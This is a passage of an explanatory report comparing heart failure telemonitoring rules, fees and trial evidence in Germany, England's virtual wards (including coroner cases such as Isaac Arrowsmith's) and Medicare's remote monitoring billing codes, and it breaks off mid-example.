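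Each day the patient sends her weight, her blood pressure, an electrocardiogram of at least 30 seconds and a rating of how she feels. Software raises an alert if a reading crosses one of the limits that the centre sets for her in consultation with her treating doctor. The centre must review the alert by the next working day. If the alert may call for medical action, the centre notifies the treating doctor on the day of the review, giving the time, the relevant readings and, where appropriate, a suggestion. The doctor has 48 hours to confirm receipt and tells the centre what action followed. If the doctor doesn't reply, the centre must ask for a reply. The treating doctor decides whether to change the patient's treatment.

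These are the latest times that the agreement allows:

| Reading arrives | Centre reviews it and notifies by | Treating doctor confirms by |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, ordinary monitoring | Friday | Sunday |
| Friday, ordinary monitoring | Monday | Wednesday |
| Friday, intensified monitoring | Saturday | Monday |

The 48 hours include weekends because the agreement makes no exception for them. A practice that closes at noon on Friday would have to confirm the Thursday alert while it is shut, or miss the deadline.

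Both deadlines concern communication between doctors. The agreement sets no deadline for phoning the patient or changing her tablets, or for the centre to follow up when it gets no answer. *Telemonitoring for Chronic Heart Failure* (Spethmann, Hindricks and colleagues, 2024) gives a limit of 24 hours for processing an alert, but under the agreement a Friday alert can wait until Monday.

### Weekends, absences and missing readings

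Under ordinary monitoring, nobody has to look at data on Saturdays, Sundays or public holidays, so a reading from the Thursday before Easter might not be reviewed until the following Tuesday. For patients at higher risk, the two doctors can agree on intensified monitoring, in which the centre reviews alerts by the next day, including weekends and public holidays. They need a written agreement, which also sets out when the centre may take over the treating doctor's tasks.

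Even intensified monitoring does not require anyone to be at the centre at night, though the sensors and software may well keep running. Yet when the committee announced its decision, Monika Lelgemann, who chaired the responsible subcommittee, said the technology would guarantee monitoring around the clock if necessary.

The centre can also stand in when the treating doctor is temporarily unavailable, if the two have arranged this beforehand. It can then change treatment itself but must report to the treating doctor afterwards. Without such an arrangement, a centre that sees a dangerous reading while the practice is closed must notify a doctor who may not be there. A careful centre would settle this for every patient at the start, including those on ordinary monitoring.

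If readings are missing or unusable, the centre must follow up by the next working day and, if necessary, get the patient to send them again. If an implant transmits only when something happens, the system must test the connection every day, so that a lack of transmissions reliably means there is nothing to report. The centre also calculates how much of the expected data each patient sends, and informs the treating doctor if the share stays below 80% in two consecutive half-years. Under the agreement, this triggers a conversation about whether the patient can keep up, although Spethmann and colleagues call 80% mandatory. After three months, after twelve months and then every year, the doctor and patient review with the centre whether monitoring should continue.

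### When one cardiologist holds both roles

A cardiologist who was already treating the patient may also act as her monitoring centre if the practice meets the requirements. G-BA allowed this to avoid breaking up existing relationships. It regards feedback between two doctors as a condition for the method's benefit, and acknowledges that this arrangement removes it. G-BA relies instead on the cardiologist's records, which must show that the cardiologist has seen each alert that might need action and must state what followed.

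Such a record can show months later that an alert was missed, but it does not remind the cardiologist on the day the alert arrives. A practice could restore part of the check by having an assistant review all open alerts every afternoon. The agreement requires written internal procedures but does not specifically require this one.

### What the centre records and reports

For each patient, the centre records the alerts, the result of each review, its notifications to the treating doctor and the action that followed. It also records any treatment it started while standing in for the doctor, the reasons for intensified monitoring and its suggestions for improving therapy. The regional physicians' association, which licenses the centre, can ask to see these records. Every quarter, the treating doctor receives a report on trends in the readings, the alerts that seemed to need action and the share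 of days with complete data.

The centre must also send the regional association yearly statistics by 30 April. The first were due in 2024, when the deadline was extended to the end of May for that year only, according to KBV's guide for the centres, *Telemonitoring bei Herzinsuffizienz* (2024). The statistics cover the number and age of patients, the completeness of data, notifications per patient, hospital admissions for acute worsening before and during monitoring, and how often the centre stood in for the treating doctor. The centre reports separate figures for implants and external devices, and for ordinary and intensified monitoring. KBV compiles the statistics into a national report, and each centre can compare itself with the others.

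The yearly statistics do not include deaths, response times or notifications that the treating doctor failed to confirm. A centre that regularly reviewed alerts two days late would look the same in these statistics as a prompt one, unless more of its patients went to hospital. The patient records should contain much of the missing information, so the association could check response times by asking for a sample of them.

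### Who gets paid for what

The treating doctor can bill 65 points for each full five minutes spent assessing whether monitoring is suitable and explaining it, up to three times in four quarters. The doctor can then bill another 128 points per quarter for confirming alerts, informing the centre, phoning the patient and reviewing whether monitoring should continue. In 2022 these fees were €7.32 and €14.42. KVBW, the physicians' association in Baden-Württemberg, lists a 2026 rate of 12.7404 cents a point for outpatient surgery. At that rate, the fees would be €8.28 and €16.31. These fees come on top of the capped budgets that cover much of outpatient care.

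At the same rate per minute as the first fee, 128 points pay for just under ten minutes of the doctor's time a quarter. That is ample for a stable patient, but with an unstable patient, a single alert that requires a phone call and a message to the centre could use it all. The doctor is paid nothing extra for further alerts that quarter.

The monitoring centre charges its own fees for instructing and monitoring the patient, with a supplement if it reviews data at weekends and on holidays. Sources disagree about whether insurers also pay for the equipment. *Chance Telemonitoring* (2024), a position paper by the heart-implant maker Medtronic, says they pay only for the doctor's work, not for the technical infrastructure. But *The present and future of cardiological telemonitoring in Europe* (2025), by Helms, Boriani and colleagues, lists a flat fee for external devices.

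Insurers have paid a flat fee for external devices, such as scales and blood pressure monitors, since the service began. Implants need a transmitter in the patient's home, but until mid-2025 the fee schedule included no payment for one, on the assumption that the patient had received it with the implant or would get it through the insurer. Medtronic's complaint was therefore partly right when it appeared. Since 1 July 2025, doctors have been able to bill €396.67 for a transmitter, under a decision by the Bewertungsausschuss (2025), the committee of doctors and insurers that sets the fees. They can bill this once in four quarters and at most three times per patient, or €1,190 in total, unless a new implant requires a new transmitter. The fee covers running costs and replacing a broken transmitter, and the manufacturer may not charge anyone more.

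The monitoring centre receives no separate fee for its own equipment, software licences or data transmission from external devices. It has to pay for them out of its monitoring fees, so it bears the extra cost if a vendor raises its prices.

### TIM-HF2 and Tele-HF

The strongest support for monitoring with external devices comes from TIM-HF2, a publicly funded German trial that ran from 2013 to 2018. Spethmann and colleagues report that it randomised 1,538 patients who had been in hospital with heart failure in the previous 12 months. All received usual care, and half also sent daily readings to a centre staffed day and night by specialist doctors and heart failure nurses.

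Over one year, the monitored patients lost an average of 17.8 days to unplanned cardiovascular hospital stays or death, compared with 24.2 days in the control group (P = 0.046). There were 7.9 deaths per 100 patient-years with monitoring and 11.3 without. On these figures, monitoring about 29 patients for a year would prevent one death. This estimate is uncertain because the data are compatible with a reduction in the death rate of anywhere from 4% to 50%. Patients and doctors knew who was being monitored, which may have influenced decisions about admission but probably had little effect on the number of deaths.

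Tele-HF, an earlier American trial, found no benefit from telemonitoring. Chaudhry and colleagues, who published it in 2010 as *Telemonitoring in Patients with Heart Failure*, randomised 1,653 patients who had recently left hospital. Those in the monitoring group were to phone an automated system every day, answer questions about their symptoms and key in their weight. Within 180 days, 52.3% of them had died or been readmitted for any reason, compared with 51.5% of patients in usual care.

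| | Tele-HF | TIM-HF2 |
|---|---|---|
| What patients sent | Symptoms and weight, by phone keypad | Weight, blood pressure, electrocardiogram, oxygen level and self-rated health, from connected devices |
| Who reviewed it | The patient's cardiology practice, on weekdays | A specialist centre, day and night |
| Main outcome | Death or any readmission within 180 days | Days lost to death or unplanned cardiovascular admission in a year |
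| Result | No difference | 6.4 fewer days lost |

### Whether the organised response made the difference

TIM-HF2 had a specialist team always ready to respond, but that may not be why it worked, because the trials also differed in their sensors, outcomes, health systems and the drugs available at the time. Patients used the systems differently too. In Tele-HF, 14% of the monitoring group never made a call, which left staff with no readings to respond to, and by the end only 55% were calling at least three times a week.

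The first TIM-HF trial, from 2008 to 2010, is a better test because it used the same kind of centre, staffed day and night. It found no reduction in deaths. Its patients could have last been in hospital up to two years earlier, and a later subgroup analysis led the researchers to recruit more recently discharged patients for TIM-HF2. A recent hospital stay is not enough either, because all the Tele-HF patients had had one. Monitoring may work only if the patient was recently unstable and a team acts on the data. That would explain all three results, but the researchers formed this idea after seeing the first TIM-HF data, and no trial has varied the two conditions separately.

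The committee based its own case for an organised response mainly on evidence from implants. Of 15 trials it had reviewed earlier, only one, IN-TIME, showed a significant reduction in deaths. The 664 patients in that trial had implants that could send data every day. For the half who were monitored, a centre reviewed the data and made sure that the treating doctors noticed alerts, and the doctors had clear rules for what to do next. Of the monitored patients, 3.0% died, compared with 8.2% of the others (P = 0.004). If monitoring had no effect in any of the 15 trials, the chance of at least one P value this low would be only about 6%. The benefit is therefore probably real, but the committee inferred the reason for it afterwards, from what made this trial unusual. Admissions for worsening heart failure did not differ between the groups, which makes it harder to say how monitoring saved lives.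 Biotronik, which made the implants, paid for the trial.

In the OptiLink-HF study, 1,002 patients had implants that could detect fluid in the chest, and doctors had two working days to react to an alert. About 24% of the alerts never reached them, and in 40% of cases the response was inappropriate, for example because the patient was contacted too late or not at all. Overall, monitoring brought no benefit. A later analysis suggested that patients did better when doctors handled the alerts properly, but those patients may also have been easier to reach and treat.

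Judging by the trials together, an organised response seems necessary but not sufficient. IQWiG also considered training, automatic measurement, patient selection and depression, but could not identify a decisive factor. The service that German insurers now pay for differs from the one in TIM-HF2. Its ordinary version has weekday review, as Tele-HF did, and a doctor outside the centre decides on treatment. The service is limited to patients with a low ejection fraction, while TIM-HF2 also accepted others. TIM-HF4, a registry study due to begin in 2025, is meant to show how patients fare under everyday conditions.

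### How many patients take part

Spethmann and colleagues estimate that 150,000 to 200,000 patients are eligible. Medtronic, citing a parliamentary paper, reports that about 3,500 insured patients were receiving the service "at the end of 2020". That is roughly 2% of those eligible. Doctors could not bill for the service until 2022, so either the year is wrong or the 3,500 figure counts patients in earlier projects.

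Uptake has probably grown since then, and the yearly statistics should show by how much. But in October 2025, *A heart failure network model*, by Paitazoglou, Jurczyk and colleagues, still described access as very limited, with few centres for the number of patients and most of them in cities. Distance should matter little for reading data, but it matters more if a centre works mainly with doctors it already knows.

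### Hospitals, nurses and paperwork

Many patients qualify because of a hospital stay, but Spethmann and colleagues describe the service as completely separate from inpatient care. Helms and colleagues consider this strict separation the biggest hurdle in the German health system. A patient can leave hospital and have no monitoring until a doctor outside the hospital has assessed her, found a centre and arranged the equipment. This delay can fall in the first month after discharge, when many patients are readmitted.

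Medtronic argues that the rules gave the centres to office-based cardiologists largely to keep the fees within regional outpatient budgets. It wants hospitals to be able to run centres and large centres to serve the whole country. Medtronic sells implants, so these changes would also suit its business. Hospitals are not excluded as completely as the company suggests, because the quality agreement admits doctors and institutions with special authorisation to treat outpatients, which hospital doctors can obtain. KBV's guide for centres also provides for centres that span several regions. The committee left treatment with the patient's own doctor because this doctor usually knows the patient's whole situation, and the large shared centre in the Netherlands shows how easily such knowledge gets lost.

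In northern Germany, Paitazoglou and colleagues brought 12 local networks of hospitals, general practitioners, cardiologists and rehabilitation clinics under common procedures. The yearly rate of heart failure readmissions fell from 20.3% to 17.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Because they compared the years before and after 2021, the pandemic may also have affected the figures.

They report that funding for heart failure nurses remains inconsistent. A centre can pay nurses from its monitoring fees, and the agreement allows them to do much of its work. The funding gap is for work beyond handling alerts, such as teaching patients and phoning them after discharge, which may matter a great deal. In the German INH trial, nurses phoned patients regularly and discussed readings that the patients had taken themselves, with no automatic transmission. The main outcome, which combined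 deaths and readmissions, did not differ between the groups, but fewer patients in the nurse group died.

Schutzmeier, Rücker and colleagues (2026), in *HI-PLUS*, describe a trial that gives such work to trained medical assistants in cardiology practices. The assistants phone patients, follow their readings on a platform shared with the cardiologist and general practitioner, and consult one of the doctors when they see a warning sign. The trial aims to randomise 56 groups of practices with 1,350 patients and to compare quality of life after a year. It was due to end in June 2026, and the April publication reports only the design and a pilot study. If patients do better, the trial will support the package as a whole, but it cannot show whether the training, the calls or the monitoring was responsible, because the intervention group receives all three.

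Paperwork is a fairly small problem for the treating doctor, who needs no licence and has no prescribed forms to fill in. The committee estimated that a monitoring centre's application would take about half an hour and cost €26.35. It gave no estimate for keeping records on each patient, which is more work and is ongoing. KBV expects suitable software to produce the yearly statistics without much extra effort. Medtronic objects more broadly that Germany pays outpatient doctors mainly for contacts with patients, so a doctor whose monitoring prevents visits may lose income. The quarterly fee of €14 or €16 offsets some of that loss but will not replace the income from many visits.

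### Automated sorting in the centres

Every German centre uses simple automated triage, because the agreement requires software that checks incoming data against each patient's limits. The limits and algorithms must be defined beforehand, so a doctor can trace why an alert appeared. Spethmann and colleagues wrote in late 2024 that artificial intelligence was not yet eligible for use in standard cardiac monitoring.

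Researchers are testing artificial intelligence outside the standard service. Telemed5000, a German-Austrian project with a budget of about €2.4 million, examined how it could fit into the work of a monitoring centre. The aim is a system that would let centres look after thousands of high-risk patients. Such software could combine several readings to decide whose data a nurse should see first, and learn at what point a particular patient tends to deteriorate.

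Researchers are also studying the patient's voice, which may change as fluid collects in the lungs. Early data suggested that speech analysis could predict heart failure events up to three weeks ahead. One pilot study tested a voice app in 40 patients with acute heart failure. Telemed5000 is now studying speech in dialysis patients, and researchers at the Charité hospital in Berlin and the Mayo Clinic in the United States are testing it in people admitted with acute heart failure. These studies can show whether the voice changes with the amount of fluid, but a centre would also need to know how many false alerts the software produces among stable patients at home. Even with a correct alert three weeks early, the treating doctor would face a difficult decision within the usual routine about whether to change the drugs of a patient who feels well and has a normal weight.

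## England's virtual wards: hospital teams, community nurses, care workers and families

An English virtual ward takes over the whole treatment of an acute illness, usually for a few days, whereas in Germany a monitoring centre watches the readings and the patient's own doctor stays in charge of treatment, often for years. NHS England's *Virtual wards operational framework*, the national guidance of 2024, defines a virtual ward as a substitute for a hospital bed, with the staff, tests, drugs and equipment that a hospital would provide. Some patients enter from home or the emergency department instead of going into hospital ("step-up"). Others leave a hospital ward early and finish their treatment at home ("step-down"). Both groups should stay no longer than 14 days.

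The framework also excludes standalone remote monitoring, work to prevent deterioration, and checking on people who no longer need acute care. The 78-year-old woman who weighs herself every morning because of her heart failure would therefore not qualify for a virtual ward. She might qualify for a week if she became so breathless that she needed diuretics through a drip.

Many virtual wards do little or no remote monitoring. The Health Foundation, a charity, found it on 71% of wards for circulatory conditions, 67% of respiratory wards and 39% of wards for people with frailty (cited in Lindsay, Cunnington and Dixon-Woods, 2025, *Why is implementing remote monitoring in virtual wards (Hospital at Home)*). People with frailty have so little physical reserve left as they age that a minor illness can cause a sharp decline. Staff on wards without remote monitoring rely on visits and phone calls.

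In January 2026, England's virtual wards had 12,725 "beds", and patients occupied 11,474 (90%) of them, according to HSJ (2026), a trade journal for health service managers. Capacity had grown by 98 beds in a year, compared with 992 the year before. NHS England advises caution with such figures on its official statistics page, *Virtual Ward*. A virtual bed is a place on a team's list, so the total partly reflects how many patients each team thinks it can look after.

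### Who holds clinical responsibility

A senior clinical decision-maker assesses the patient and decides whether to admit them, overseen by a consultant, a general practitioner, or a nurse or therapist who practises at consultant level. Under NHS England's *Supporting clinical leadership in virtual wards*, the assessment should meet the same standard as for a hospital bed. The patient has to consent, knowing the risks, and the team records an escalation plan. One named clinician, either a general practitioner or someone of consultant standing, is accountable for everyone on the ward. If the patient comes from a hospital ward, accountability passes to that clinician before the patient leaves the hospital. Someone of the same standing must review the patient within 24 hours of admission.

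The team discusses every patient at a daily board round, which must include medical input. A senior decision-maker, who need not be the accountable clinician, oversees the round. Staff should also check each patient at least once a day, for example with NEWS2, a score based on breathing, oxygen, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and alertness. Hospital and community organisations may each supply part of the team, but NHS England makes the virtual ward "fully responsible for the patient". When several organisations run a ward, the nominated lead provider is accountable for its clinical governance.

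The ward must have staff from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m., seven days a week. Overnight, each area makes its own arrangements, often with the out-of-hours general practitioner service, community night nurses or the NHS 111 phone line. Patients need to know whom to call, and NHS England recommends that the day team hand over its concerns in a set format and give the night services access to the treatment plan. The named clinician remains accountable overnight, but the person who answers a patient's call may work for another organisation and never have heard of the patient.

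The team sets an expected discharge date at admission and checks every day whether the patient still needs acute care. At discharge, responsibility passes to the patient's general practitioner, community nurses or another service. The ward should tell the practice and the community pharmacy about any changes to medicines. The guidance includes no step for the practice to confirm receipt, whereas a German doctor has to confirm each notification from a monitoring centre. *Investigation finds patients suffer harm as electronic communications fail* (2025), from the safety investigators at HSSIB, reports that hospitals' electronic discharge summaries were often late or incomplete, or that recipients missed the information, and that patients came to harm.

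### What NICE asks of monitored wards

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on treatments and technologies. Its guidance HTE13 covers the software platforms that virtual wards use to monitor people over 16 with an acute respiratory infection. It applies to a frail patient with pneumonia but not to one with a urinary infection.

NICE allows these platforms to be used while researchers collect more evidence, and sets rules for managing the risk. A healthcare professional must assess in person whether the patient is suitable. Plans for monitoring, escalation and discharge must be in place on admission. A healthcare professional should follow up any alert.

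NICE's rule on alerts is stricter than the practice in Rotterdam, where software closed most blood pressure alerts before a nurse saw them. NICE expects software to grade alerts, for example as red, amber or green. This helps nurses decide which to open first, but they must still open the rest. The recommendation sets no deadline for follow-up.

The guidance also says that platforms using continuous wearable monitors should respond to trends rather than single readings, which set off too many alerts. Oxygen sensors need to be validated on black and brown skin, because some overestimate oxygen levels in these patients, and staff could miss that a patient is getting worse. NICE still wants evidence on how many alerts virtual wards produce, how many are false, how many deteriorations they miss and how much work falls on carers. Until those figures exist, a ward has to guess how many nurses it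 needs to handle alerts.

### Three days at home

In this invented example, a man of 84 who is frail and a little forgetful lives alone. A home care worker comes for 20 minutes every morning and evening, and his daughter lives nearby. On Friday he goes to the emergency department with pneumonia. The hospital team decides that the virtual ward can treat him at home, where a community nurse will give him an antibiotic through a drip every day. He gets a finger probe and a tablet computer that sends his readings to the ward.

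| When | Handover | Duty | How it can be dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, 4 p.m. | Emergency doctor to virtual ward | Take over his treatment | The doctor writes "virtual ward" in the notes, but nobody sends the referral |
| Friday, 6 p.m. | Virtual ward to community nurse | Give Saturday's antibiotic | The request joins Monday's list |
| Friday, 7 p.m. | Virtual ward to daughter | Take a reading at bedtime | Nobody asks whether she can be there |
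| Friday, 8 p.m. | Virtual ward to out-of-hours service | Respond during the night | The night doctor cannot open his treatment plan |
| Saturday, 8 a.m. | Care worker to virtual ward | Report that he is drowsy and has not eaten | She writes it in her agency's notes, which the ward cannot see |
| Saturday, noon | Community nurse to virtual ward | Act on a worse NEWS2 score | The board round was at ten and the next is on Sunday |
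| Saturday, 11 p.m. | Daughter to out-of-hours service | Get help for his confusion | She rings the ward's daytime number and waits for morning |
| Sunday, 3 p.m. | Virtual ward to practice, care agency and daughter | Change him to tablets and arrange a blood test | The practice is closed and the agency's chart still lists the old tablets |

In two cases published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, coroners described similar failures in ordinary community nursing. In Katrina Insleay's case, the hospital and the community team had no formal, documented handover, and the nurses could not see hospital records without requesting them. In Susan Clissold's case, district nurses missed several weekly visits because the team was short of staff. Neither case involved a virtual ward, but a virtual ward that borrows community nurses also depends on their records and staffing.

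The care worker noticed the man's drowsiness four hours before the nurse arrived. She and the daughter probably see more of him than anyone else on the list, but neither works for the health service. Under the framework, social care staff join the daily discussion "when required". A ward could give the care worker a number to ring and start each patient's review by asking what she and the family have noticed since the day before. This would cost little and might have brought the nurse's visit forward to nine o'clock.

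### Why staff doubted monitoring for frail patients

Lindsay and colleagues studied why so few frailty wards used remote monitoring. In 2024 they interviewed 42 people across the UK for an average of 40 minutes each: 25 frontline healthcare staff, seven researchers or evaluators, five people in regional or local NHS operational roles, three who worked in policy and two who supplied or advised on technology. They interviewed no patients or carers, so the study's findings about paid carers are based on what others said about them. An advisory group of six people with experience of frailty or caring commented on the work.

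One clinician had met the managers of a home care service whose workers' visits were already timed to the minute. The clinician pointed out that a reading takes longer when a frail person is wearing several layers of clothing and the first attempt fails. A five-minute reading would take up a quarter of the invented patient's 20-minute visit. Carers were also reluctant because monitoring brought new risks and responsibilities. A worker who sees a low oxygen reading can hardly ignore it and go to her next client, but she may not have been trained to interpret it.

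Wards expected patients or their families to take the readings and do more to manage the illness. Many frail patients could not do this because of physical or cognitive problems, so a relative, if there was one, had to do it. Some homes had no Wi-Fi. One service tried smartwatches, which did not work well on very frail skin and were too heavy for some people.

Staff had to learn to use the equipment, interpret the readings and respond to them, and then teach patients and carers. One evaluator had seen patients receive devices without an explanation, become anxious and need another visit the next day. A clinician said that by the time patients who were on the ward for only a day or two had worked out how to use the equipment, it was almost time to take it away.

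Separate monitoring teams also caused problems. In one area, the monitoring team was not on the community care record at first, so visiting nurses could not see its advice. The nurses worried that both teams would do the same job, or that neither would.

Staff also disagreed about overnight monitoring. One manager asked what would happen if a patient on 24-hour monitoring got worse while the service was closed. A clinician said that a hospital would not take all these measurements overnight either, unless the patient was in high-dependency or intensive care. That argument holds only if the virtual ward stops measuring overnight, or at least tells the family that nobody is checking the readings.

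Most of the clinicians preferred judgement and conversation to device readings, and one said their service had the devices only to secure funding. A policy-maker suspected that staff sometimes failed to offer monitoring because they assumed older people would not want it. The researchers recruited partly through social media and interviewed online, which they thought might favour people who like technology. If so, frailty staff in general could be even more sceptical. The researchers recommend that a service decide before it starts who will oversee the readings, who will respond, and whether that changes outside core hours.

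The University of Manchester's *New study examines how safety is delivered in NHS virtual wards* (2026) summarises a later study that did include patients and carers, based on observations and interviews at four sites in north-west England. It reports that virtual wards could be a safe alternative to hospital for some patients, but that patients and families took on work that clinicians do in hospital. They watched for symptoms, managed the equipment and responded when the patient got worse, especially at night. The researchers suggest combining technology with home visits.

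### The referral that nobody sent

The best-documented English case is Isaac Arrowsmith's. He was 19 and had haemoglobin Rainier disease, an inherited blood disorder that raises the risk of clots. The coroner's report on his death, *Isaac Arrowsmith* (Davies, 2026), gives the sequence of events.

On 19 December 2025, an ambulance took him to Macclesfield District General Hospital with chest pain and difficulty breathing. His symptoms fitted either a chest infection or a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lungs). The hospital diagnosed pneumonia and sent him home with antibiotics, without testing for a clot. He returned the same day, coughing up blood, and again went home. On 31 December his general practitioner doubted that an infection explained everything and referred him for tests. Before he could have them, he went back to the hospital, coughing up more blood.

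The hospital doctor still thought the patient had a chest infection but wanted more investigations, and sent him home "under" the respiratory virtual ward, for follow-up in 48 hours. Nobody referred him to the ward that day. If anyone had, the ward would have refused him as unsuitable and the hospital would have admitted him.

He came back that evening, as staff had told him to do if he coughed up more blood. The medical team saw him in the early hours of 1 January and sent him back to the waiting room to see a consultant, but nobody told him the plan. He left at 8.45 p.m. without seeing the consultant. According to Enable Law, his family's solicitors, he believed that the virtual ward would follow him up. The next day he became confused and struggled to breathe, and he stopped breathing before the ambulance arrived. He died of a pulmonary embolism.

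The coroner concluded that the missing referral, and the misunderstanding about which patients the ward could take, caused or contributed to his death. If he had been in hospital when he deteriorated, staff would have resuscitated him successfully. She also found that doctors had given too little weight to his blood disorder, but she could not say that this had probably contributed.

No device failed in this case. A virtual ward can notice missing readings or a missed visit only for patients on its list. The plan should also have been questioned, because follow-up after 48 hours does not match a service that must review new patients within 24 hours and discuss them every day. Such a plan looks more like the safety-netting that the national framework excludes. The referral would have protected him even though the ward would have turned him down, because a refusal would have sent the decision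 back to the hospital.

The hospital's own review missed all this. His parents learned of the missing referral at the inquest, after the trust's lawyers quickly found it in response to a question. In its reply to the coroner, *Inquest into the death of Mr Isaac Arrowsmith* (2026), East Cheshire NHS Trust explains that emergency and respiratory staff took part in the review, but nobody invited the virtual ward team or nursing staff. The trust accepts that a member of the ward's clinical team would probably have spotted the gap. Reviewers will now receive a list of the services that must take part and a prompt to check referrals.

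The trust also considered an electronic alert for patients with a raised risk of clots. It decided against one because so many conditions raise the risk that it could not define reliable criteria, and because extra alerts might distract staff from important ones. It chose posters, teaching and a better risk assessment in the patient record instead. The coroner understood that the trust was separately correcting its staff's misunderstanding of the virtual ward. None of the actions listed in the letter requires the ward to confirm that it has accepted a patient before the patient goes home, a step that would have exposed the error on 31 December.

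One death cannot show how often referrals go missing. But if other hospitals also review such deaths without the virtual ward team, they will tend to undercount missing referrals.

A simpler device, a wrist alarm, was involved in the death of Anoush Summers, a frail 77-year-old who lived alone and was prone to falls. According to InquestIQ's *Anoush Summers*, a copy of the coroner's report, someone reported on 6 January 2024 that her alarm was broken, but nobody repaired or replaced it. She fell some time after 4.45 p.m. on 11 January. A carer found her at nine the next morning, still wearing the alarm, and she died of hypothermia two days later. The coroner found that the lack of a working alarm had probably contributed to her death, and warned an east London council that more people could die, as Patient Safety Learning reports. Carers had been due to visit twice a day in the five days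 between the fault being reported and her fall. Their visits could not replace the alarm overnight, and somebody needed to be responsible for getting it repaired.

### Work without pay

When a hospital sends a patient home, carers take on some of the nursing. *Virtual wards and hospital at home*, a briefing from Parliament's science office, POST, records stakeholders' concerns that carers need enough support to cope. *A UK guide for the implementation of Hospital at Home training placements* (Haywood, 2026) describes services as fully responsible for the patient, but also says that staff share a higher level of risk with the patient and those close to them. A daughter who stays overnight to check her father's breathing carries part of that risk, although she is outside the clinical hierarchy.

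NHS England acknowledges that virtual wards may leave unpaid carers with more to do. It says staff should treat carers as equal partners, direct them to a formal assessment of their own needs and respect their right to choose how much care they give, including none. Carers should also know what to do if they can no longer manage. These safeguards help, but carers may still find it hard to refuse if the patient would otherwise spend the night in a crowded emergency department. Refusing would be easier if staff asked them in private and had another plan ready.

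The framework says local services should ensure "sufficient funding arrangements" when the ward delegates tasks to staff outside the NHS, including social care staff. It does not set a rate or specify which budget the money should come from. The home care agency needs to settle both before the first visit, because its worker will have no spare time on the day.

General practitioners have reason to object too. Their out-of-hours services may respond to the ward's patients at night, and after discharge their practices take over, check new prescriptions and arrange blood tests. Dutch general practitioners insist on consenting to such work and receiving a personal handover. In England, virtual wards should keep reviewing out-of-hours contracts in case the wards create extra demand, and the out-of-hours services can use this to argue for more money. The framework's promise to fund delegated tasks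 covers staff outside the NHS and does not mention the practices' work after discharge.

### Who pays now

The national programme provided £450 million reserved for virtual wards over two years, ending in March 2024. Integrated care boards, the local bodies that plan and buy NHS services, now have to fund virtual wards from their general budgets. *Virtual Wards* (Smyth, 2025), a health minister's written answer to Parliament, confirms that there is no national target for the number of beds. Technology suppliers told HSJ that some areas had cut or paused their budgets and that others wanted proof of cash savings before expanding.

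NHS England cites an evaluation of more than 22,000 step-up admissions to virtual wards in south-east England, in which every 2.5 admissions were associated with one fewer emergency hospital admission. If the ratio reflects cause and effect, about three in five of those patients would not otherwise have been admitted to hospital. For them, the work that families did at home would have added to existing care.

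Healthcare Management's *Virtual ward study finds no impact on hospital admissions* reports a University of Sheffield study of 236,741 patients, which found that virtual wards had no effect on admissions, hospital stays or readmissions, though the services may have been too small to make a difference. Malhis, Bond and colleagues pooled randomised trials in *Virtual healthcare compared to hospital care for acute and post‐acute illness* and found similar death and readmission rates at home and in hospital. This supports the safety of treating suitable patients at home, but does not show whether a virtual ward will free any beds.

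Short-term budgets also affect equipment purchasing. A technology adviser told Lindsay and colleagues that a hospital with one year's funding cannot enter a ten-year partnership with a supplier. One supplier said that price had counted for more than 60% of the score in an old tender, and that clinicians who had invested time in a company were angry when procurement staff replaced it.

The government has promised new payment models for urgent care and a national platform for remote monitoring, HTN reports. In November 2026 it announced £40 million for general practices to look after up to 300,000 vulnerable patients over the winter, according to National Health Executive's *£40m GP Support Programme Aims to Keep 300,000 Vulnerable Patients Out of Hospital*. The money, about £133 a patient, pays practices for preventive care, not for work that virtual wards pass on to them.

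The Department of Health and Social Care's *New personalised care to keep 1.8 million people out of hospital* (2026) sets out a larger plan for many of the same people. Neighbourhood support teams of general practitioners, community health staff, social care and voluntary organisations are to take responsibility for co-ordinating frail patients' care, with remote monitoring where appropriate. The plan should reach at least 1% of the population by April 2027. In time, patients, families and professionals are to have a single number to call at any hour, which would have helped the daughter in the invented example on Saturday night. The neighbourhood team will still have to hand acutely ill patients over to the virtual ward and take them back afterwards.

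## Medicare's payment rules and the companies that do the monitoring

Medicare, the US public insurer for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people, pays doctors' practices a separate fee for each part of remote monitoring. Many practices pass most of the work, and some of the money, to a company whose nurses have never met the patient. In November 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, decided to stop paying for contracted staff starting in 2029.

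### What Medicare pays for

CMS began paying for remote physiologic monitoring, which covers readings such as weight, blood pressure and oxygen, in 2019, according to McDermott+'s *CMS proposes sweeping remote monitoring changes following OIG scrutiny*, an analysis by a health policy consultancy. In 2022 it added remote therapeutic monitoring, which follows things like pain, breathing exercises and whether patients take their treatment. The two families now have 17 billing codes between them. These are the main ones for physiologic monitoring, with approximate national rates for 2026:

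| Code | What it pays for | Condition | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99453 | Setting up the device and teaching the patient | Once, at the start | $22 |
| 99445 (new) | Supplying the device | Readings on 2 to 15 days out of 30 | $52 |
| 99454 | Supplying the device | Readings on 16 days or more out of 30 | $52 |
| 99470 (new) | Staff time | First 10 minutes in a calendar month | $26 |
| 99457 | Staff time | First 20 minutes in a calendar month | $52 |
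| 99458 | Staff time | Each further 20 minutes | $41 |

A practice can bill only one of the 10-minute and 20-minute codes for a given month, and only one of the two device codes for a given 30 days. Billing for staff time also requires at least one live conversation with the patient or a caregiver that month.

CMS sets each rate by assigning the service a number of relative value units, which represent the work and expense involved, and multiplying them by a conversion factor. For most clinicians, this factor was $33.40 in 2026, according to CMS's *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026). The first 20 minutes of staff time are worth 1.55 units, so the rate is $51.77 (1.55 × $33.40) before local adjustments raise or lower it.

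Until 2026, Medicare paid a practice nothing for 15 or fewer days of readings, or for 19 or fewer minutes of a nurse's time. Connor Knapp, sales director at the monitoring company CoachCare, welcomes the new codes for shorter periods as "more right-sized" (Knapp, in *CMS's 2026 Final Rule*). The evidence behind the prices is thin. The American College of Cardiology's *Dive Into the 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule* (2025) reports that too few doctors answered the survey meant to set them. CMS therefore kept the old values and calculated the new ones from them by ratio. The codes are due for another survey in January 2028.

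### One patient's month in dollars

Suppose the 78-year-old woman with heart failure lives in the United States and starts monitoring on the first of the month. She weighs herself on 26 days. A nurse spends eight minutes looking at her readings, twelve on the phone about her swollen ankles and four checking that her weight has come down.

- Set-up and teaching: $22
- Device, 26 days of readings: $52
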